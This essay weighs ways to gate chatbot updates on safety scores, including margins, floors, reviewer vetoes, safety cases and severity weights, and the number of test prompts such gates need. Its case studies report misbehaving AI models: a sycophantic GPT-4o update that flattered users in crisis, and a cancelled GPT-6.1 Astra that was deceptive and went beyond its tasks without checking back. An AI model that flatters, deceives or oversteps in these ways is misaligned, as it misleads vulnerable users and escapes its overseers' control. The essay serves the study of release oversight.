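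A floor also depends on the test behind it, and a test can become too easy as models improve. A 95% floor rules nothing out once every version passes the test, but models may not be able to reach 95% on a harder replacement, such as OpenAI's current tests. Someone then has to choose a new floor, probably after seeing the latest model's scores, which is what setting limits in advance was meant to avoid.

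The measurement may change even when the category keeps its name. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets evolve, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across its reports. The October 2025 version scored 0.959 on sexual content involving minors, and the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.829 in the August 2026 report. This 13-point difference could partly or wholly reflect a harder test or a stricter grader. The developer can't correct for that with a fixed number, but it can by running a frozen model on the new test with the new grader. If the developer built the new test from the failures of recent models, though, an older model will look somewhat better beside them than it should.

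The most serious objection to a fixed floor is that a good model can decline unnoticed until it reaches the floor. All three of OpenAI's versions from May to August 2026 would have met a 90% floor on sexual content involving minors, even though the measured violation rate rose from 0.9% to 7.8%. Raising the floor to 97% after the May update would have exposed the decline, but a floor that the company raises when the model improves is no longer fixed.

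Floors are therefore better at ruling out unacceptable models than at protecting good ones. To protect a good model, it seems better to compare updates with a frozen copy of the best proven version, because this reveals slow declines and the developer can run the copy on new tests. The developer still has to replace that copy from time to time, but just after a candidate has failed against it is a bad time to do so. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years and that an automatic rule handle the updates in between. A developer could likewise replace its frozen copy only at such a review, on a date fixed in advance.

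## The case for judgment at the time of release

Margins and floors protect people only from harms on the developer's list, and OpenAI's list in August 2025 didn't yet include emotional reliance or mental health. Because of this gap, those who favor judgment at release want the people who approve a release to consider everything known about the candidate that day, including what nobody planned to measure. They don't object to measurement itself.

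Much of that knowledge is never expressed as a pass rate. Testers talk with the candidate for hours, staff try it on their own work, and sometimes one conversation is alarming enough to outweigh a thousand good test results. People can also read the answers behind a score. Suppose a candidate fails eight more extremism prompts per thousand than the incumbent, which a one-point margin would allow. A specialist who reads the eight answers may find that the grader mistook history essays for propaganda, in which case the model hasn't become worse, or that one of the answers is a usable plan for recruiting teenagers.

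People who decide at the time of release can also consider the consequences of blocking an update. A half-point margin on extremism, set in advance, would have blocked the October 2025 update regardless of how that affected people in distress.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this a requirement. According to the paper, nobody can justify deploying an advanced model without sufficiently understanding the decision itself, the system in its setting and the reasons for thinking the system safe enough. A manager could check that 13 losses are within 13 margins and approve a release without understanding any of these.

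### The GPT-4o launch of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good test of this view, because OpenAI published an account of how it decided to launch.

Only some of OpenAI's tests could block a launch, and those dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It was working on more tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but it had used such tests more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, including emotional reliance.

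Experienced staff also spent a lot of time with each new model before launch. OpenAI called these sessions "vibe checks", and they were meant to catch what the automated tests missed. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the existing version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

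In April the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to launch because users had liked the model.

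The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of what users then reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." After an hour of conversation with another user, it began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

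By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, its engineers tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

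### What the case proves

This model would have passed a numerical gate built from OpenAI's blocking tests. No margin could have caught the sycophancy, because the tests had no category for it, and the only warning came from people. But the decision-makers wrongly overrode that warning, even though they had the test results, the user data and the testers' doubts in front of them, much as supporters of judgment recommend.

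A supporter of judgment could answer that OpenAI trusted a number too much. This answer has some merit, especially since the A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks as evidence that the model was good, but a model trained to win approval will probably get it. Still, anyone who decides at the time of release has to weigh numbers against impressions, and a favorable number is easier to defend in a meeting than a feeling, even without pressure to launch.

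Supporters of fixed limits can answer that the missing category should simply be added. Anyone who had compared the Model Spec with the list of blocking tests would have noticed that OpenAI discouraged sycophancy but didn't test for it before launch. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that developers can't foresee the harms that matter. But adding this category wouldn't cover the next one that nobody thinks of, and OpenAI admits that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

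Hindsight also makes it easy to overrate the testers. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers say a model feels slightly off and it then turns out fine. If they feel this way about most updates, blocking a release whenever they do would stop many good ones. A developer could check this fairly easily by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

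Judgment is also hard for outsiders to check. Georgetown Law's brief asks who authorized the April update and what threshold it had to meet. A company with a published regression budget could answer the second question by citing that budget.

### A model that OpenAI did hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and tended to go beyond the task without checking back for directions. The concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorized behavior, and a table of separate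 margins leaves out that kind of weighing.

So people can stop a release, even an expensive one. But it isn't clear that their judgment was necessary here. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. A margin on deception might have blocked it too. Better evidence for judgment would be a model that people stopped even though all its scores were fine and that later proved harmful.

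Jackson approves of the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it, because it has a financial incentive to have the best model on the market. Jackson also cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published the same day about GPT-6 Astra, the version already in use. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 and rejected GPT-6.1, but without a published number, outsiders can't tell what standard it applied or whether that standard changed between the two decisions.

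### Safety cases

A company can leave the release decision to human judgment and still require the people who want a release to argue for it in writing, in what is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Safety cases are already used in the car industry, in healthcare and for high-rise buildings.

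A safety case divides one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose a chatbot company claims that replacing the incumbent with the candidate won't noticeably increase harm. Its safety case might contain these parts:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tests cover every behavior that the company's policy rules out | A list that matches each policy to a test |
| The loss in each category is smaller than the margin | Non-inferiority tests |
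| The scores predict how the model will behave in real use | Past scores compared with what happened after launch |
| The company would notice a mistake and undo it quickly | Monitoring and a rehearsed rollback |

A table of scores supports only the claim about margins. A company that relies on such a table is assuming the other three claims, and to make a safety case it has to write them down and defend them. In April 2025, anyone defending the claim about coverage for GPT-4o would have had to admit that there was no sycophancy test. The claim about quick recovery would also have looked doubtful, since the old version was not fully restored until about five days after the rollout began.

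On September 28, 2026, the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power.

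OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company handles risk from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model starts in research, then goes to OpenAI's staff and finally to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move, and OpenAI may withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

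Before its staff use a model for everyday work, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of internal programming work to see how the model tends to behave. What OpenAI learns from staff use then helps it decide on public release. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews the warnings its monitoring raised during staff use.

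This is a much wider range of evidence than OpenAI described for GPT-4o, and a margin written months earlier could hardly cover all of it. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and 日本時事新聞 mentions no score that would settle this. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, the group only recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A safety case makes the leaders' reasons easier to inspect, but it doesn't commit them to a particular decision.

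Safety cases for advanced AI are also new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that there is still little guidance on how to use risk analysis results in a safety case, and treats as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which criticizes a proposal to make a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. On this view, auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgments and might favor some companies, and dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval". Ideally, Westover would have a competent team judge everything by looking at the whole picture, but doesn't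 think companies and governments could agree on this or put it into law.

Westover worries mainly about models that could escape human control or help someone do enormous damage. The objection seems weaker for the harm categories in a regression budget, because a company can measure how often a chatbot gives a bad answer about self-harm. A budget could also supply some of the missing principle. The company would have to show in every safety case that all losses are within margins it set before it had any scores to defend.

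### Letting both numbers and people block

The GPT-4o case is a reason to let people stop a model that passed its tests, but not to let them release one that failed. Under a one-way veto rule, either the numerical gate or the reviewers can block a candidate, but the reviewers can't release one that failed the gate unless someone signs a waiver, a recorded decision to release it anyway.

| | Reviewers don't object | Reviewers object |
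|---|---|---|
| Every loss is within its margin | Release | Block |
| Some loss exceeds its margin | Block unless someone signs a waiver | Block |

OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o applies only when the metrics look good and people object. Whether this rule would have stopped the update depends on what the testers, who could only advise, would have done with a veto. If OpenAI had asked each of them for a yes or a no, one might have said no, but calling the model "slightly off" is much weaker than clearly objecting to it.

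The rule can block more bad updates, but also more good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the gate catches 70% of bad updates, the reviewers catch 50%, and each wrongly blocks 10% of good updates. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of bad updates get past both, but together they block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, of good ones. The benefit depends on the reviewers noticing problems that the tests miss. If they only catch updates that the gate would have blocked anyway, 30% of bad updates still get through. Reviewers should therefore spend time with the model and not just with its test results.

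The veto doesn't weaken the statistical guarantee behind fixed margins. If a non-inferiority gate wrongly releases a model in at most 5% of attempts, a veto can only lower that rate, while waivers can raise it.

Supporters of fixed margins would still dislike the veto, because a team can train its model to stay within a 2-point limit but not to satisfy a reviewer's feeling, and a reviewer might be harder on one team than on another. They would probably accept a veto more readily if the reviewer had to describe the behavior and give examples, which the company would then turn into a test for the next release. In April 2025, this might have turned a vague unease about tone into a sycophancy test before the launch instead of after it. Supporters of floors object that every block leaves the incumbent in service, even when the incumbent itself is unacceptable, and that a veto would lead to more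 blocks.

People who favor judgment would object that the rule treats release as the only dangerous choice. If the current model is failing people in a crisis, keeping it hurts them too. Reviewers will tend to be too cautious, because they need a waiver to release an update that fails a preset limit and may never hear about the people who would have been helped by a good update they vetoed.

This seems to merit a concession, but not a change to the rule. Under a half-point margin in October 2025, OpenAI could still have released its update by writing a page or so accepting a 0.8-point loss on extremism in return for far better answers to people in distress. However, the rule gives the person signing no way to work out whether the gain is worth the loss, and those who favor severity weights think a developer should settle that in advance as well.

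## The case for weighing harms by severity

People who favor severity weights object that separate limits, whether margins or floors, can block an update that would reduce harm overall.

Suppose an update lowers the violation rate on harassment from 10% to 6% but raises the rate on self-harm from 1.0% to 1.5%. A company that allows the self-harm rate to rise by at most a quarter of a percentage point would block it. If users have 10,000 conversations a month in each category, blocking the update prevents 50 self-harm violations a month but allows 400 harassment violations that the update would have prevented. That may well be the right choice, but the company has made it without working out how much worse a self-harm violation is than a harassment violation.

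### Adding up expected harm

The alternative is to convert every change into a common unit and add them up:

Δ*H* = Σ (*e* × Δ*v* × *w*)

For each category, *e* is the exposure, the number of conversations in which the harm could come up. Δ*v* is the change in violation rate from the incumbent to the candidate, and *w* is the severity weight. The company releases the candidate if the total is zero or less, or below a small limit fixed in advance. Many violations hurt no one, so the weight has to reflect both how likely a violation is to hurt someone and how badly.

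In the example, suppose a harassment violation has a weight of 1 and a self-harm violation has a weight of *w*. With 10,000 conversations in each category, the weighted change in harm is −400 + 50*w*, so the update does net harm if a self-harm violation is more than 8 times as bad as a harassment violation. If harassment conversations are five times as common, the change is −2,000 + 50*w* and the threshold rises to 40 times. A company that considers a self-harm violation 20 times as bad should therefore block the update in the first case and release it in the second, even though the pass rates are the same in both.

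Anterola, Ball and colleagues use similar arithmetic for cyberattacks and biological weapons in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They multiply the number of attempts per year at each kind of attack by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm they expect without AI. They also adjust for how widely the model is available, since a model that anyone can download and alter may do more harm than one that runs only on its developer's servers. But they offer their cyber figures only as illustrations, don't intend the calculation to decide releases, and found too little evidence on biological attacks to support any numerical limit. Comparing two versions of a chatbot should be easier, because many of the unknowns are the same for both.

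The violation rates also have to reflect real conversations. If the gap between rates on difficult test prompts and rates in ordinary use differs by category, the total will be wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a better measure for this purpose, which is how often several OpenAI models broke the company's policies in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. These rates cover all the sampled answers, so they already combine exposure with violation rate.

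| Category | GPT-5.1, violations per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.0 | 88.7 | +35.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 24.9 | +5.2 |
| Violence | 11.3 | 11.4 | +0.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Extremism | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4 | 7.2 | −2.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 | 13.2 | −10.4 |
| Harassment | 70.4 | 56.0 | −14.4 |
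| Hate | 38.0 | 17.8 | −20.2 |
| Total | 232.9 | 225.0 | −7.9 |

With equal weights, GPT-5.2 did slightly less harm than GPT-5.1. If violent wrongdoing counts more than about 2.5 times as much as every other category, GPT-5.2 did more harm. That threshold rises to about 6 if sexual content also counts only half as much as the other categories. So whether a real update is judged more harmful can depend on fairly modest differences in the weights, and OpenAI could only have forecast the rates behind this comparison before the release.

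### Where the weights could come from

Expert panels are an obvious source of severity weights. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the five worst risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. Used as weights, these scores would treat false information as almost exactly as bad as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, even though the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Part of the problem is that the scale's "severe" level runs from about 100 casualties to 1 million deaths.

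The ranking also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th when all the experts named their top three concerns, but 20th by severity, which only specialists in each risk had rated. The panel judged whole areas of risk over five years, so a company would still have to work out how much one bad answer contributes to the risk.

Surveys of the public have a similar problem with scales. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post. On a five-step scale of how upsetting a post would be, Americans' average score for the worst kind, child exploitation imagery, was only 1.88 times the score for the mildest, which was mostly clickbait. The researchers also asked how large a fine the poster should pay and how much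 Facebook should spend to remove the post at once, and the ratio based on these amounts was almost 15.

That difference could decide whether a company releases an update. In the example with equal exposure, the break-even ratio is 8. No two harms on the five-step scale are that far apart, so a company using that scale would always release the update, while one using the money scale could block it. The figure of 15 itself depends on how Jiang and colleagues treated extreme answers. Participants could enter any amount, and after seeing fines as high as $100 quadrillion, the researchers capped the top 5% of responses.

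Rankings also differed between countries, mostly for harms in the middle of the list. Posts depicting self-injury ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. A company with users all over the world would have to decide whose ranking to use.

Weights based on measured injury are less objective than they sound, because even financial losses are hard to count. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 and an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide. The first figure includes only reported losses, while the second adds spending on defense. Still, a company could make its weight 30 times as large by choosing the second. Tracing a suicide or a lasting emotional dependence to a chatbot's answers is probably even harder.

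California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. As an exchange rate, that would be $20 million per person. The top level of the scale that Saeri and colleagues used starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which would be $100,000 per death. The two rates differ by a factor of 200. Nobody meant either threshold as an exchange rate, though, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent.

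Disagreement this wide rules out a precise weight, but a company may not need one. It could write down a range, for example that a self-harm violation is 10 to 30 times as bad as a harassment violation, and release an update only if total harm falls at both ends of the range. The update in the earlier example would fail if self-harm and harassment conversations were equally common, which gives a break-even figure of 8, and pass if harassment conversations were five times as common, which raises the figure to 40.

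OpenAI's October 2025 update might well have passed such a test. In percentage points, its gain on mental health was about 80 times its loss on extremism, so with equal exposure, an extremism violation would have to be more than about 80 times as bad as a mental health violation to outweigh that gain. If the break-even figure falls inside the company's range of severity weights, the weights don't determine whether the update passes, and people have to decide.

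### How existing tests grade severity

The best-known industry benchmark doesn't grade severity. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the nonprofit MLCommons with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. A chatbot's overall grade depends on the share of its answers that break the benchmark's rules, usually compared with a reference system's share. An answer that helps someone make nerve gas counts the same as tax advice without a disclaimer. The benchmark also grades each category separately, so readers can tell such failures apart, but the overall grade amounts to the expected-harm formula with equal exposure and equal weights. A graded severity scale is only a possible future improvement.

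Counting all harms equally is still a choice of weights. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about social media, where research and content moderation implicitly prioritize some harms over others.

OpenAI also reports only whether an answer breaks its policy. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on gore and disallowed sexual content. OpenAI used an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users, and further restricted gore and sexual content for users it believed were under 18. It didn't argue that gains elsewhere made up for the worse results. A company that can contain a loss in this way has less need to decide how much weight to give it.

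Other tests do grade severity, usually in steps. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has severity levels from 0 to 7, which *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) merges into four bands from safe to high. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a language model scores the intent behind each request from 0 to 10, and scores of 7 or more indicate lethal or catastrophic consequences. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) puts both death and complete financial ruin at the top of a seven-point scale.

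Explicit weights are less common. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test, counts results in severe areas of use three times as much as those in mild ones, and results in moderate areas twice as much. These weights are too close together for the loss on self-harm in the example to outweigh the gain on harassment.

A single weight for a whole category may also be too crude. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a privacy violation can be a draft the user can still undo or a disclosure nobody can take back. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained mainly to refuse with models trained to give as much help as is safe. The second kind's failures tended to be less harmful. If the candidate's self-harm violations in the example were half as bad on average as the incumbent's, its 150 violations would do as much harm as 75 of the incumbent's. The incumbent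 commits 100, so the update would reduce harm in both categories.

To weigh harms by severity, the company has to grade every failed answer, and automatic graders disagree badly. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a finding by Nasser that agreement between language models acting as judges was about 0.04 on absolute scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each judge was fairly consistent with itself, however, so the company should at least use the same judge for the old and new versions of the model.

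### What goes wrong when scores are multiplied

A risk matrix is a table that turns ratings of a harm's frequency and severity into a priority. A common way to build one is to score each harm from 1 to 5 on both and multiply the scores. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such tables can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose frequency and severity are scored on scales where each step stands for a tenfold increase. Insults score 3 for frequency and 2 for severity, while help with a bombing scores 1 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 6 for insults and 5 for help with a bombing, so insults look worse. But multiplying the quantities behind the scores gives 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 units of harm for insults and 10 × 100,000 = 1 million for help with a bombing.

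According to Cox, a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do worst when the most severe harms are also the rarest. In that case, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), a random ranking can be better than the matrix. Chatbot harms seem to follow this pattern, since GPT-5.2 had about 110 sexual content violations for every extremism violation.

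This objection applies to using step numbers as weights, not to the expected-harm formula, which multiplies actual rates by actual ratios. On the scale in *MME-Safety*, for instance, a request with lethal consequences can score 7 and one with minor, reversible consequences 1, but hardly anyone thinks seven minor harms are as bad as a death.

### Needless refusals as a cost

If only violations count, a model that refuses every request gets the best possible score. It would pass any margin or floor on the harm categories and earn AILuminate's top grade, which requires violations in at most 0.1% of answers. A company therefore needs to test harmless requests too and give needless refusals their own weight. For the medical benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians rated the benefits and harms of possible actions. The benchmark similarly includes a "do nothing" option and measures the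 harm of inaction.

Suppose the update in the example also raises the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 2%. With a million such requests a month, it would cause 10,000 more needless refusals. If each is one-hundredth as bad as a harassment violation, they offset the benefit of avoiding 100 of the 400 harassment violations. With equal exposure, the added refusals lower the threshold for net harm: the update does net harm if a self-harm violation is more than 6 times as bad as a harassment violation, rather than more than 8 times.

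The same arithmetic can work against safety, because a popular chatbot gets far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Cutting the refusal rate by one percentage point on 100 million requests would avoid a million refusals, which count as much as 10,000 harassment violations at the same weight. If a self-harm violation is 20 times as bad as a harassment violation, avoiding those refusals could offset 500 more self-harm violations. Refusals also annoy customers, so the company has a commercial reason to give refusals too much weight.

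### Harms that a company may not trade

Results like this lead some people to reject any trade between the worst harms and lesser ones. If one violation involving sexual content about minors weighs as much as 1,000 insults, then avoiding 1,001 insults justifies one more such violation. Raising the weight to a million would still allow the trade, but only if it avoided more than a million insults. The children put at risk also wouldn't benefit from the avoided insults. Leading AI companies have accepted a related idea for severe risks. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Anterola and colleagues quote, they agreed to set thresholds at which such risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

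Supporters of weights can answer that when a company blocks a good update over one extra violation, the current model goes on harming people whom the update would have spared. Treating a harm as infinitely bad also means that a chance difference on a single prompt can outweigh every other result. This seems a good reason to treat only a few harms this way, but not to abandon the approach.

A compromise is to sort the categories into tiers:

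| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Help with weapons of mass destruction, sexual content involving minors | No tolerated loss |
| Middle | Self-harm, extremism | A margin for each category |
| Bottom | Insults, gore, needless refusals | The weighted total may not rise |

An improvement in a lower severity tier can't offset a loss in a higher one. If refusals are in the bottom tier, a model that refuses everything still fails, but fewer refusals can't make up for more self-harm violations. Some refusals belong in a higher tier, such as turning away a person who has just described taking an overdose.

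Sorting harms into tiers takes less agreement than choosing exact weights, and Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed more about the most and least severe harms than about those in between. But even the top tier could be disputed, since countries' rankings of posts that sexualize minors differed by up to 45 places.

Supporters of weights get much less from tiers than they wanted. In the example, a quarter-point margin on self-harm would still block the update even if harassment conversations were five times as common. Weights could still help with a waiver. If the company had fixed them in advance, the person deciding whether to sign could use them to check whether the update reduces total harm, instead of deciding on the spot how to trade one harm against another. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, warn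 that even ordinary product teams need long research and strong internal agreement to design a single combined score.

The company can't apply the top tier's rule literally, because no finite test can prove that a loss is zero. With a margin of zero and a 5% risk of error, a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent would pass a non-inferiority test only about 5% of the time, however many prompts the company used. Finding no violations doesn't prove there are none, either. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds that rewording a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a model that is safe on the stored prompts may fail on a paraphrase.

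In practice, "no tolerated loss" has to mean a margin close to zero and a rule that the company won't release the model until it has fixed every new failure it finds. Testing for such a small margin takes a great many prompts.

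## Can test suites detect losses as small as the margins?

To show that a candidate has lost less than 2 points in a category, a developer needs roughly 600 to 1,500 prompts, and more if the candidate really has become slightly worse. Some test sets used for published safety scores may contain fewer than 60 prompts.

### Sampling error and power

A model's pass rate depends partly on which prompts are in the test set. Suppose a model would pass 95% of all the extremism prompts that testers might have written. It will pass about 950 of a random 1,000, but 940 or 960 wouldn't be surprising. The standard error of its score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the incumbent and the candidate each get their own random 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a measured loss of 1 point could easily be chance.

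Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and a test's smallest detectable loss is the smallest loss it would detect with that probability. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, the refusal rate on a set of 10 harmful requests seemed to fall by 10 points during training, which fitted earlier reports that such training erodes safety. The effect disappeared on a set of 50 requests. But even the larger set could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so the researchers concluded only that any change was smaller than that.

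Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts *n* that a comparison needs. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂) / *δ*²

- *δ* is the smallest difference that the test should detect.
- *a* depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk it is 1.96 if differences in both directions count, and 1.645 if only losses do.
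- *b* depends on the power. For 80% it is 0.84.
- *ω*² measures how much the gap between the two versions varies from prompt to prompt. It is zero if the candidate is worse by the same amount on every prompt, and large if it is much better on some prompts and much worse on others.
- *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² measure how much each version's score on one prompt varies when it answers that prompt again. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of answers that each version gives per prompt.

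In Miller's example, *ω*² is 1/9 and the answers don't vary. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 prompts, and Miller suggests that new test sets should contain at least 1,000.

### What a margin costs in prompts

Getting several answers to each prompt reduces only the *σ* terms. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 prompts, getting ten answers per prompt instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would leave it at about 6.6 points, because the test would still cover only 198 prompts.

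A paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same prompts, needs even fewer prompts. Some prompts are difficult for any model, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt cancels out this shared difficulty. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, work out the effect for answers that either pass or fail. If the two versions are equally good, the variance of the measured difference is the share of prompts on which their results differ, divided by the number of prompts.

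Take a 2-point margin, a 5% risk of passing a bad candidate, and two versions that both really pass 95% of prompts. For a non-inferiority test, *δ* is the distance between the true change, here zero, and the margin. If each version gets its own prompts, the variance term is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and for 80% power

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.095 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470 prompts per version.

If both versions answer the same prompts and differ on 4% of them, 0.04 replaces 0.095 and about 620 prompts are enough. The same calculation for other margins gives:

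| Margin (points) | Separate prompts, per version | Same prompts, 4% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 235 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,470 | 620 |
| 1 | 5,870 | 2,470 |
| 0.5 | 23,500 | 9,890 |

These numbers hold only if the candidate performs as well as the incumbent. If it has lost 1 point, it is only 1 point away from a 2-point margin, and a paired test needs about 2,470 prompts instead of 620. If it has gained 1 point, the test needs only about 275. A team that trains its candidate to be slightly better than the incumbent in every category therefore needs much less testing.

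The 4% is an assumption that a developer should check on its development data. Even when Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the results flipped between right and wrong, and changing the hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. They had set the model to always pick the most likely next word, so these flips came from tiny rounding errors, not deliberate randomness. If two versions each passed 95% of prompts and their failures were unrelated, they would differ on 9.5% of prompts and pairing would save nothing.

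Related prompts raise the number again. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Once Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large, which made the test about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Safety tests can easily have the same problem. If a developer writes 100 harmful requests and rewords each in ten ways, it has 1,000 prompts but may learn little more than it would from 100.

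Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping prompts whose answers are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They had a model answer about 12,000 questions ten times each with a little randomness, and the answers to 5,604 questions never flipped. Removing those questions nearly halved the set but kept most of the ones that flipped when the researchers compressed the model. A developer that did this would have to widen its margin, because the same number of new failures is a larger share of a smaller set. This also seems risky for a safety test of a retrained model. Compression changes a model only slightly, whereas new training could break behavior that had always been reliable, and the developer would have dropped the prompts that could show it.

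Testing a 1-point margin in 13 categories would take about 32,000 prompts, and the developer needs fresh ones for each attempt. A large company can draw that many from its users' conversations and have a model grade the answers. But prompts that specialists have to write or check can be expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, mention a set of 510 legal contracts whose labels cost an estimated $2 million. In a category that needs specialists, a small company might have to accept a 5-point margin or admit that it can't show the loss is within the margin it wanted.

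### Finding no loss and showing that a loss is small

A noisy test makes a no-detected-harm rule easier to pass. Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show how serious this problem can be. A candidate's true loss is 20 points, and the margin is 5. The measured loss is normally distributed around 20 points, with a standard error of 10.

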